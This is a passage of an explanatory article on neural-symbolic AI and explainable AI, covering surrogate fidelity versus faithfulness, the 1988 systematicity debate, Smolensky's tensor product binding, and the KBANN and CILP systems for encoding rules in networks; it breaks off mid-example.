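# Neural-symbolic integration and how it differs from explainable AI

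## Symbols, neural networks and what an explanation should be true of

Neural-symbolic integration is a branch of artificial intelligence that combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic systems, which reason by explicit rules. Many researchers now call it neurosymbolic AI. The work began in the 1980s and has roots in the 1940s. Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods meant to make the decisions or workings of AI models understandable to people. It developed separately after 2013, in response to deep neural networks (networks with many layers) whose decisions even their builders could not explain. Most XAI methods use neither symbols nor rules.

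Neural-symbolic integration and explainable AI both offer explanations of what a network does. Such an explanation can be true of the network's answers without being true of the computation that produces them.

### One decision, made two ways

A symbol is a discrete sign, such as a word or a logical predicate, that rules can combine with others into structures. A symbolic system holds facts and rules made of such signs, together with a procedure for drawing inferences from them. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, give a toy medical rule: if a patient is over 60 and smokes, the risk is high. In logical notation:

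high_risk(X) ← over_60(X) ∧ smoker(X)

X stands for any patient and ∧ means "and". Suppose the system holds the facts over_60(Ana) and smoker(Ana). The inference procedure puts Ana in place of X, finds both conditions among the facts, and adds a new fact, high_risk(Ana). Another rule, such as one that refers every high-risk patient to a specialist, can then use the new fact as a condition. The resulting chain is also a record of the reasoning. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could show users which rules had led to a diagnosis. But somebody has to supply the predicates, and purely symbolic systems usually cannot learn them from raw images or text.

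A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. One unit is enough for the toy decision. Let x₁ be 1 for a patient over 60 and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 for a smoker and 0 otherwise. The unit computes

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With both weights at 10 and b at −15, the output is 0.993 for an older smoker, 0.007 for a patient with only one of the two risk factors, and almost exactly 0 for a patient with neither. At a cutoff of 0.5, the unit makes the same decisions as the rule.

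Training by gradient descent can find those numbers, so nobody has to choose them. It measures the error on a set of examples and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. If all three numbers start at 0, and training uses the four possible patients, the standard error measure for yes-or-no answers and a step size of 1, the output is at first 0.5 for everyone. That is too high for three of the four patients, so the first step lowers b to −0.25 and leaves the weights at 0. This moves the older smoker's output further from its target of 1, so the second step raises both weights to about 0.03. Over thousands more steps, the three numbers approach the proportions 10, 10 and −15.

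Large networks stack units in layers and feed each layer's outputs into the next, and training adjusts millions or billions of weights in the same way. The designer of the toy unit chose x₁ to mean "over 60", but no one has assigned meanings to the values in the middle layers of a network that takes pixels.

### Local and distributed representation

How easily a person can read a network depends on how it encodes things. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a representation local if it gives each entity its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities.

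Local encoding is easy to read but needs many neurons. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton asks whether a network should have a neuron for a big yellow Volkswagen. With ten sizes, ten colours and a hundred makes of car, a network needs 10,000 neurons to give each combination its own, but only 120 if it uses separate groups for size, colour and make.

The larger benefit is generalisation. If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too, and Hinton and colleagues show why a distributed network does this without any extra mechanism. Suppose a network has five units. Every ape activates units 1 and 2, chimpanzees also activate unit 3, gorillas unit 4 and gibbons unit 5. The network stores the fact about chimpanzees by adding 1 to the connection from each active unit to "likes onions". Chimpanzees now score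 3, and gorillas score 2 because they share units 1 and 2. The network then stores the fact that gibbons dislike onions by subtracting 1 from the connections of units 1, 2 and 5. Gorillas drop back to 0 and chimpanzees keep a score of 1, so the liking for onions is now specific to chimpanzees.

This makes the network hard to interpret. No single connection holds the fact about chimpanzees, and the connection from unit 1 holds part of what the network has stored about every ape. Examining units one at a time can also miss a concept that the network represents. If one unit carries a + b and another carries a − b, you can't recover a from either one alone, but half their sum is a. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a similar example, in which testing individual units finds no match with the proposed variables but changing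 coordinates reveals an exact match.

Distributed encoding does not rule out symbols. Touretzky and Hinton built a working interpreter for if-then rules inside a network that spread both the symbols and the rules over many units, though they found symbols harder to manipulate in that form.

### Inductive bias

A finite set of examples never determines what a network should do with new inputs. That depends on the network's inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. "Bias" here does not mean prejudice. Gordon and desJardins trace the definition to Tom Mitchell in 1980.

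Some of this bias comes from the architecture. A convolutional network, a common design for images, slides one small grid of weights across the picture and uses it to compute a weighted sum at every position. Suppose a layer turns an image of 28 by 28 pixels into a grid of 26 by 26 units. If every unit takes every pixel as input, the layer has 529,984 weights. A convolution with a 3-by-3 filter produces a grid of the same size with nine. This saving assumes that a useful feature occupies a small area (locality) and that a feature worth detecting in one place is worth detecting anywhere (weight sharing). Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes this as a hard constraint, since no choice of the nine weights can break it. The two assumptions have different effects. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) compares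 networks that differ only in whether they share weights, and finds that the advantage of sharing can shrink when neighbouring positions are correlated. Locality affects how many examples the network needs.

Training can add a bias of its own, such as a preference for simple functions. Fit a cubic polynomial to the three points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line y = x passes through all of them and so does the curve y = x³, along with every blend of the two whose coefficients add up to 1. The data cannot choose. Wilson adds to the training error a penalty that grows with the power of x:

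penalty = Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. With γ at 10, the penalty is 10 for the line and 1,000 for the cubic curve. The blend with the smallest penalty is about 0.99x + 0.01x³, which is practically the line. The cubic remains available if it is needed to fit later data, which is why Wilson calls this a soft bias. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) gives weight decay, a penalty on large weights in ordinary network training, as a standard example.

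The effects of architecture and training overlap. Wilson notes that an architecture can produce soft preferences too, and that vision transformers, which lack the convolutional constraint, sometimes respond more consistently to shifted images after training than convolutional networks do. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out which biases a network has, because they can't infer them from its architecture alone.

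### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

Researchers can explain a model's decision in two broad ways. They can use a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, or they can train whatever model works best and explain it afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. A common post-hoc method is to train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original, and read that instead.

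Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for readable models wherever the stakes are high. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, but a learning algorithm found a list of three rules about age and past crimes that is about as accurate. Rudin concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is often a myth, at least for data whose columns already mean something. The case is harder to make for images, where she grants that deep learning has brought major gains, but she thinks designers can still build in some readability without losing accuracy.

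A symbolic model is not necessarily interpretable. Stan and colleagues point out that how well people understand a set of rules depends on its size, its logical form and whether its predicates have familiar names. A decision tree with thousands of branches, for example, is symbolic but unreadable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that researchers have to test any claim that a method is "inherently interpretable". Researchers had made this claim about attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights some words of its input more than others, but later studies cast doubt on it.

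Many neural-symbolic systems fit neither description well. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) sorts methods by when readable states become available. A decision tree is readable before it runs, a post-hoc method provides an explanation afterwards, and a neural-symbolic model can expose readable steps while it runs, with opaque computation between them. For example, a network might process a scan and output the symbol "fracture", which a rule then uses. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that the resulting explanation describes the rule's part correctly but leaves open how the network arrived at "fracture".

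### Fidelity and faithfulness

The usual score for a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network:

fidelity = (inputs on which surrogate and network agree) / (all inputs tested)

*Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses this formula for a surrogate tree three levels deep. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the network's computation, not just its outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg describe it as accuracy about the model's reasoning process. Usage varies, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) treats fidelity and faithfulness together. For explanations that can reproduce a model's output, it measures faithfulness by how closely they do so. The distinction is worth keeping because a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still be wrong about the computation.

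Suppose a clinic wants to flag records in which the patient's form and the doctor's notes disagree about smoking. Let A be 1 if the form says "smoker" and B be 1 if the notes do. A small network has two hidden units. The first switches on when A + B exceeds 0.5, meaning at least one source says "smoker". The second switches on when A + B exceeds 1.5, meaning both do. The network flags the record if the first unit is on and the second is off. A surrogate for this network has two rules: flag the record if the form says "smoker" and the notes do not, and flag it if the notes say "smoker" and the form does not.

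The surrogate and the network agree on all four possible inputs, so fidelity is 1. But the surrogate compares the two sources, while the network counts how many are marked "smoker". When both are, neither of the surrogate's rules applies, whereas in the network both hidden units are on and the second cancels the first. If someone holds the second unit at 0, the network starts flagging these records too, which you couldn't predict from the surrogate. The two can also disagree without any tampering. Suppose the clinic switches to software that reads the documents and reports a confidence between 0 and 1. Two readings of 0.4 add up to 0.8, so the network flags the record. The surrogate treats anything under 0.5 as "no", so it counts the sources as agreeing and doesn't flag the record.

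*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that two networks can differ inside in ways that no amount of input-output testing will reveal. In its example, a network whose units feed back into one another and a simple one-way chain of units have identical input-output behaviour at a chosen delay. Certifying a claim about a network's interior with error rate α takes at least log(1/α)/D trials on average, where D measures how well each trial distinguishes the network from the nearest one for which the claim is false. For input-output tests on this pair, D is zero, so no number of trials is enough. Recording a single interior unit, however, gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

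Examining a network's internals may still leave several possible explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on the same either-but-not-both function as in the clinic example. They enumerated its parts and found many sub-networks that compute the function by themselves. They also tried two different algorithms as explanations, and both perfectly passed a standard intervention test, which changes internal values and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. We know what each hidden unit does in the clinic example because we built that network, but in a trained network the researcher has to search for a match between units and the algorithm's steps, and a permissive search can find more than one.

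The gap between fidelity and faithfulness has had consequences in practice. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model relied on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. COMPAS may depend on race only through these correlations, but outsiders can't check because its formula is secret.

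How convincing an explanation sounds, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, is a separate matter. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. A surrogate can also be a poor guide to the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that had high fidelity to a network but missed whatever made the network predict better than simpler models. Several did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

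### Whose terms?

Faithfulness alone is easy to achieve. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that every network has a trivial explanation, the complete trace of its arithmetic on a given input. The trace amounts to a formal proof that the input yields the output, but it is useless to a reader. A useful explanation has to be shorter, so its parts must be larger than single multiplications.

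People can supply those parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes an approach that starts with concepts the network might use and looks for components that correspond to them. Symbolic systems also use a vocabulary that someone fixed in advance. This makes the explanation readable from the start, but the words may correspond to something different in the network. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, since the car stops either way. Its stated reasons will seem correct until someone reuses the concepts in an ambulance, which may cross a red light but must still stop for people.

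The other approach, reverse engineering, is to divide the network into components first and then work out what each one does. The resulting explanation is more likely to describe the real computation, but it may consist of parts that nobody has a word for. Yang rejects accounts that are transparent only as mathematics, arguing that people cannot audit what they cannot put in their own concepts. An explanation in human terms therefore needs evidence that the network uses those terms, while one in the network's terms needs evidence that people can understand them. The main question in comparing neural-symbolic integration with explainable AI is which kind of evidence is easier to get.

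## Logic in neurons and the dispute over symbols, 1943 to 1990

Each unit in the earliest artificial neural networks stood for a statement by design, so nobody had to search for its meaning. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) observed that a nerve cell either fires or does not. They treated its firing at a given moment as a proposition, true or false, and worked out what logic a net of such neurons can carry out. Michel--Delétie and Sarker trace the roots of neural-symbolic research to this paper in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*.

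### Neurons that compute logic

In this model, time passes in steps, and connections (synapses) are either excitatory or inhibitory. A neuron fires if and only if, one step earlier, the number of active excitatory synapses on it reached its threshold and no inhibitory synapse was active. Thresholds and connections never change.

Suppose neurons A and B each have one excitatory synapse on a third neuron. With a threshold of 1 the third neuron computes OR, and with a threshold of 2 it computes AND:

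| A | B | Active synapses | Fires at threshold 1 (OR) | Fires at threshold 2 (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | yes |

If B's synapse is inhibitory instead and the threshold is 1, the neuron computes "A and not B". To compute "not B" alone, a neuron needs an extra input that is always active, so that it fires at every step unless B inhibits it. Without that input, the count is 0 when B is silent and can't reach the threshold. McCulloch and Pitts proved that without such an input, a net with no loops can compute a logical expression only if the expression is false whenever all its inputs are false.

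They applied the method to an illusion. If something cold touches the skin for a moment, the person feels heat, but if it stays there they feel only cold. Let H and C be the skin's receptors for heat and cold. The net follows two rules:

heat felt at t ← H at t−1, or (C at t−3 and not C at t−2)

cold felt at t ← C at t−2 and C at t−1

If C fires at step 1 only, the heat neuron fires at step 4 and the cold neuron never fires. If C fires at every step from 1 onwards, the cold neuron fires from step 3 and the heat neuron never fires. These rules completely explain the net's sensations because they cover everything the net does.

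Different nets can implement the same rule, however. For example, the clinic's network for spotting disagreement about smoking and the two rules of its surrogate can each be built as a net of three such neurons that gives its output after two steps. McCulloch and Pitts noted that every expression they could build corresponds to an indefinite number of different nets, and that an observer cannot infer the net from its behaviour alone.

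They also showed that a fixed net with loops can reproduce the behaviour of a net whose connections change, but they denied that this equivalence explained learning, which they took to be a lasting physical change. Someone still had to choose every connection by hand. Such a net, given a tape and the means to read and write on it, can compute every number that a Turing machine can, so in principle neurons and general-purpose computers have equal computing power.

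### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system contains physical patterns (symbols), combines them into expressions, and runs processes that turn expressions into new ones. If they were right, every intelligent thing, including people, works by manipulating symbols, and a suitably programmed computer can be intelligent. Their evidence came from people who solved logic puzzles aloud or on paper, step by step, and from programs that reproduced those steps.

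The hypothesis is trivial unless a symbol must stand for something and be able to combine with other symbols. If any number inside a machine counted as a symbol, a neural network running on a digital computer would satisfy it. So it matters whether the activity inside a network has parts with meanings of their own, and this question became the centre of the dispute in 1988.

### The argument from systematicity

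By then connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with neural networks, had produced systems that learned their own weights, such as NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English from examples. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that the brain might work as a network of neurons, but denied that connectionism could describe thought because, in their view, connectionist representations have no internal structure.

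Their simplest illustration is the inference from "A and B" to "A". A symbolic machine can have a rule to write P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The rule covers any two expressions, however long, because the machine responds to their form. A network might instead have a node labelled "A and B" with a connection to a node labelled "A". Activating the first node activates the second, so the network makes the same inference, but no part of the "A and B" node means A. The labels are there only for the reader, and changing them wouldn't affect how the network runs. To get from "C and D" to "C", the network needs two more nodes and another connection. Anyone who explained the network from its labels would attribute to it a general rule that it doesn't have.

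The argument from systematicity extends this to people:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We don't find people who have one ability without the other.
2. This calls for an explanation, because abilities can be independent. Someone who learns a language from a phrase book can memorise any line without the rest.
3. Shared parts would explain it. A person who has "John", "Mary" and "loves", and can arrange them as noun, verb and noun, has everything needed for both thoughts.
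4. If each thought has its own node, the two have no parts in common. A designer could include one and leave out the other.
5. The mind's representations therefore have parts, and the mind is not a connectionist network at the level at which it represents things.

An older argument, from productivity, was that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, which a finite list of nodes can't cover. Connectionists could reject the premise by pointing to how badly people cope with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity doesn't depend on assuming an unlimited capacity. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that systematicity generally holds for animals too. Otherwise, they argued, it would be common to find animals that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but can't learn to pick the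 one with the triangle larger than the square.

Distributed representation does not settle the matter. A network may represent a cup by a pattern of features that includes "has a handle", but "has a handle" is not part of "cup" the way the word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary". Connectionists had suggested tagging features with roles, which turns the thought into the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, where the agent is the one who acts and the patient is the one acted on. But if the thought that Bill hates Sally is added, the combined set is the same as for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because nothing in it ties Mary to the loving. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would fix this, but the number of features would then approach the number of sentences. John-agent and John-patient would also be unconnected, so systematicity would remain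 unexplained.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can have structure, since a network can implement a Turing machine and so any symbol system. But they argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking, and the network would explain only how the symbols are implemented. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma: connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought, in which case it offers no alternative to one.

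Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is weakest in the step from "symbols can explain systematicity" to "symbols guarantee it". A programmer can write a grammar in which "John" may appear only as a subject. Such a system manipulates symbols but cannot use "John" as an object, as people can. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never pass through a stage with such a grammar, but this does not follow from the use of symbols alone. Their premise that connectionists do without structured representations is also disputed. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply that connectionists had made numerous attempts to build such representations, so this could not be the main point of disagreement.

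### Symbols as an approximation

Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, rejected both options in the dilemma. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he placed connectionist models at a level between symbols and neurons. Their numerical variables correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use to describe a task. An account based on concepts and rules can be useful but is only approximately true, and the precise laws hold among the finer features.

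His later paper, *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), compares this to particle physics, where particles come in a discrete set of species but the states physicists use to describe them form a continuous space. He thought the discrete structures of language similarly sit inside a continuous system, and that symbol manipulation can only approximate the processes that operate on those structures.

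This changes what a symbolic explanation of a network can achieve. If the network implements a symbol system, a correct set of rules describes each step of its reasoning. If Smolensky is right, even the best rules will be wrong for some inputs, and the steps they describe may not match anything the network does. Calling a network "approximately symbolic" could excuse almost any mismatch, so he had to give the claim content by showing how a vector could contain a structure at all.

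### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents each word by a vector and a sentence by the sum of its word vectors. If John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), then "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" both sum to (4, 3), leaving out the vector for "loves", which is the same in both. The sum identifies the people involved but not who loved whom. This is an example of the binding problem, the question of how a network ties an item to its position or role. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, show that the problem arises well beyond language. For example, 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 contain the same elements, as do "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P".

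One solution is to give each position its own units. NETtalk did this with seven groups of input units, one for the letter it had to pronounce and three for the letters on each side. Smolensky objected that this treats positions as separate registers, as in a conventional computer, and so gives up distributed representation for the positions. Another solution is to use a separate vector for every pairing, such as "John as agent". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that this requires very many vectors and doesn't capture how the pairings are related. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same complaint about role-tagged features.

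### A tensor product representation by hand

Smolensky's solution was to compute the vector for each pairing from a vector for the item and a vector for the role. The items are called fillers. A tensor product representation has the form

S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

where each f is a filler vector, r is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the outer product. The outer product of two vectors is a grid of numbers. The entry in row i and column k is the i-th number of the filler times the k-th number of the role.

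Keep John as (1, 2) and Mary as (3, 1), and let the agent role be (1, 1) and the patient role (1, 2). For John as agent, the top row is 1 × 1 and 1 × 1, and the bottom row is 2 × 1 and 2 × 1. The other pairings work the same way, and adding two grids entry by entry gives the sentence:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Mary as patient | 3, 6 | 1, 2 |
| **Sum: John loves Mary** | 4, 7 | 3, 4 |
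| Mary as agent | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| John as patient | 1, 2 | 2, 4 |
| **Sum: Mary loves John** | 4, 5 | 3, 5 |

The two sentences now have different representations, although they use the same four vectors. In a network, each entry of the grid is the activity of one unit, and every unit helps represent both people. If the roles were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first column of the grid would hold the agent and the second column would hold the patient, so separate registers are a special case of this scheme.

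To find out who fills a role, one multiplies the grid by an unbinding vector. For the agent, this vector must give 1 when multiplied with the agent role and 0 with the patient role. The vector (2, −1) does so, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 and 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. Applied to "John loves Mary", it gives

top row: 4 × 2 − 7 × 1 = 1

bottom row: 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 2

The result is (1, 2), which is John. The unbinding vector for the patient is (−1, 1), and it gives (−4 + 7, −3 + 4) = (3, 1), which is Mary.

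Smolensky proved that this recovery is exact if each role has a single filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the patient role were (2, 2), twice the agent role, any vector that gave 0 with one would also give 0 with the other, so no unbinding vector would exist. At most two role vectors of two numbers each can be independent, so adding a third role for the verb would require role vectors of at least three numbers.

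A simpler procedure uses the role vector itself to unbind, but this works cleanly only if the roles are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two of them gives 0. The roles here are not orthogonal, so multiplying "John loves Mary" by the agent role (1, 1) gives (11, 7), which is two parts John and three parts Mary. The wrong person has the greater weight because the patient role vector points in nearly the same direction as the agent role vector and is longer.

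The representation can also support processing that depends on structure. A layer with four weights can turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". It computes (x, 3x − y) from each row (x, y) of the grid, so the row (4, 7) becomes (4, 5) and the row (3, 4) becomes (3, 5), as the table requires. The same four weights swap agent and patient for any fillers, and the layer never extracts John or Mary. This fits Smolensky's view that operations on structures can be mathematical relations between patterns of activity, with no series of symbolic steps in between.

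Fodor and Pylyshyn's example with two couples is a harder case. If the network simply adds "John loves Mary" to "Bill hates Sally", each role has two fillers, and the sum is again the same as for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Smolensky described the same confusion for strings of letters. One remedy is to build the roles themselves from parts, so that "agent of loving" is the outer product of a vector for "loves" and a vector for "agent". A few verbs and a few basic roles then generate all the combinations, without a separate, unrelated feature for each. But the representations become large. Fillers of 100 numbers and roles of 10 need a grid of 1,000 entries, and each further level of nesting with roles of that size multiplies the number of entries by ten.

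### Did the reply succeed?

Fodor and Pylyshyn had anticipated something like composite roles. They held that features that combine by rules of syntax are symbols again, and that anyone who builds a network with them has conceded the argument. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin later made a nearly opposite objection, that the parts of a tensor product are not really present. A symbolic machine can act on "John" because a copy of that symbol is on its tape, whereas no row or column of the grid for "John loves Mary" is (1, 2). Fodor (1997) still argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's solution did not work.

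The swapping layer is a good answer to the objection about missing parts, because its behaviour depends on who fills which role even though neither filler appears separately. It is a weaker answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's original demand, because they wanted to know why minds are always systematic, and Smolensky showed only that a network can be. A designer gets systematicity by choosing tensor products, much as a programmer gets it by choosing a grammar without gaps. By the time *On being systematically connectionist* appeared in 1994, researchers had proposed many other networks to meet the challenge, and it was generally unclear whether any of them did.

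### Aims for those who wanted both

Smolensky argued that artificial intelligence researchers who ignored networks would lose the flexibility and robustness that networks offer, while those who ignored symbols would be stuck with simple tasks. Using networks merely to run symbolic programs might add speed and tolerance of faulty hardware, but the result would be as brittle as any other symbolic program. He therefore wanted a system that gets the benefits of symbolic structure while still processing it as a network does, by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel. His paper also appeared in *Connectionist Symbol Processing*, a collection edited by Hinton.

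The largest gap was learning, because the designer chooses the fillers and roles in a tensor product representation of this kind. Some connectionists thought this unnecessary, since a network with the right learning rule would find its own representation of language, as a child does. Smolensky replied that the learning rules of 1990 were not powerful enough, an objection that no longer applies to language models. Another reply, which has held up better, was that even if a network did learn such a representation, someone would still have to explain how it worked, and observing networks had failed to explain even those that performed far simpler tasks. Much later, researchers including McCoy and colleagues tested whether large trained networks arrive at tensor products on their own.

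Meanwhile, people who wanted to combine rules with learning had a more immediate need for ways to put an expert's knowledge into a network before training and to extract rules from it afterwards. The dispute left open how exact those extracted rules could be. If Fodor and Pylyshyn were right about what structure requires, a network that reasons well contains rules that researchers could in principle recover exactly. On Smolensky's view, any rules they recovered would be approximations, and they would have to measure where the approximation failed.

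## Writing rules into networks and reading them out, 1988 to 2005

McCulloch and Pitts could build a net for a logical rule, but they had to choose every connection by hand. By the late 1980s researchers could train networks with hidden layers by backpropagation, which adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to the error. Some combined the two methods by translating an expert's rules into a network, training it on examples, and then trying to translate the trained network back into rules. This became known as the neural-symbolic cycle.

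### KBANN: from a rule to a unit

The best-known early system for the first two steps was KBANN. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) credit McCulloch and Pitts and the logician Stephen Kleene with the idea of building logic out of units. Towell and Shavlik's contribution was to train the networks built this way. The rules need only be approximately correct, since training can repair them.

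KBANN turns each fact into an input unit, each intermediate conclusion into a hidden unit and each final conclusion into an output unit. Each unit works like the one in the toy medical example, with the same function σ, except that it subtracts its constant, called the bias, instead of adding it. For a rule whose conditions must all hold, KBANN uses these settings:

- weight ω for each ordinary condition
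- weight −ω for each negated condition
- bias (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of ordinary conditions

Towell and Shavlik found that ω = 4 works well. Take the rule D ← A ∧ B ∧ ¬C. It has two ordinary conditions, so the bias is 1.5 × 4 = 6. Two inputs show how the unit behaves:

A and B true, C false: 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, and σ(2) = 0.88

A, B and C all true: 4 + 4 − 4 − 6 = −2, and σ(−2) = 0.12

Every other input also gives −2 or less, so the unit is on only when the rule applies.

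When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN sets the bias of the conclusion's unit to ω/2 so that any one of the rules is enough to activate it. It first gives each rule with more than one condition its own unit. Otherwise, with the rules D ← A ∧ B and D ← E ∧ F, all four conditions would feed into D with equal weights, and A and E together would activate D as easily as A and B.

At this point the network can only reproduce the expert's rules. KBANN therefore adds inputs that the expert considers relevant but that are missing from the rules, and fully connects neighbouring layers by adding connections with weights close to zero. Training can strengthen these connections if the rules lack a condition, or weaken the original ones if a condition is wrong.

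The network's initial outputs are close to 0 or 1 even where they are wrong, and the usual squared error makes these mistakes slow to correct. Suppose an output is 0.01 and should be 1. The correction is the error multiplied by the slope of σ at that point, 0.99 × 0.0099, or about 0.01. Towell and Shavlik switched to the cross-entropy error, which cancels the slope and leaves a correction of 0.99.

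### What the rules were worth on DNA

Towell and Shavlik's main test was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes, among sequences of 57 letters. A colleague derived fourteen rules from the biological literature. The rules require a promoter to have, among other things, one of several letter patterns about 35 positions before the start of the gene and another about 10 positions before it. They were so strict that they rejected all 53 promoters in the data along with the 53 other sequences, and so classified only half the examples correctly, no better than chance.

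The rules were very useful as the starting point for a network. After training, KBANN made fewer errors on new sequences than six methods that learned from examples alone, and fewer than two methods that biologists had proposed. With few training examples, its error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of an ordinary network, but the gap narrowed to about four points with 80 examples. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50.

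Towell and Shavlik tested whether the rules helped only by suggesting a good layout for the network. They kept the layout but replaced the starting weights with random ones. The resulting networks generalised worse than KBANN, so the content of the rules mattered too. KBANN was also at least five points more accurate than two systems that revised the same rules directly, without a network.

KBANN had more difficulty with the second test, which was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that a cell keeps when it makes a protein and the parts it removes. The 23 starting rules recognised 40% of one kind of boundary and 3% of the other. With few training examples, KBANN again did much better than an ordinary network, but with the largest training set it did about two points worse. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules were too sparse to help much, or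 that they kept the network from finding a solution very different from the one the rules describe.

Expert rules are an inductive bias like any other, and help less as the amount of data grows. They can also do harm. In artificial tests with deliberately corrupted rules, some networks got stuck in poor solutions even though the errors were not severe.

### CILP and the meaning of a program

KBANN's weight of 4 came from experience, and it does not guarantee that the network follows the rules. The unit for D outputs 0.88, not 1, when its rule applies. Suppose another rule has five conditions, each the conclusion of a rule like D's. When all five hold, the weighted sum is 5 × 4 × 0.88 = 17.6. The bias is 18, so the output is about 0.4 and the network misses a conclusion that the rules support.

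Garcez and Zaverucha (1999), in *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system*, dealt with this by calculating how large the weights must be. Units in their system, CILP, have outputs between −1 and 1:

h(x) = 2 / (1 + e^(−βx)) − 1

Here β sets how steep the function is. A unit counts as true if its output is at least some cutoff a, and as false if it is at most −a. Consider a rule with k conditions, all with weight W. The weakest input that should activate it has every condition at a, which gives a sum of kaW. The strongest input that should not has one condition at −a and the rest at 1, which gives (k − 1 − a)W. CILP puts the threshold halfway between the two. The weight must then be large enough for the output to reach a in the first case and −a in the second:

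W ≥ (2/β) · ln((1 + a) / (1 − a)) / (m(a − 1) + a + 1), with a > (m − 1) / (m + 1)

The number m is the largest number of conditions in any rule or the largest number of rules that share a conclusion, whichever is greater. With β = 1, a = 0.5 and m = 2, the bound is 4.39. If W = 4.5, a rule with two conditions has a threshold of 3.375. When both conditions are only just true, the sum is 4.5 and the output is h(1.125) = 0.51. When one is fully true and the other only just false, the sum is 2.25 and the output is h(−1.125) = −0.51. The first output still counts as true and the second as false, so errors can't build up from one rule to the next.

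This allowed Garcez and Zaverucha to prove a theorem about whole programs. Here is a small one, with two facts and two rules:

over_60 ←

smoker ←

high_risk ← over_60 ∧ smoker

refer ← high_risk ∧ ¬in_treatment

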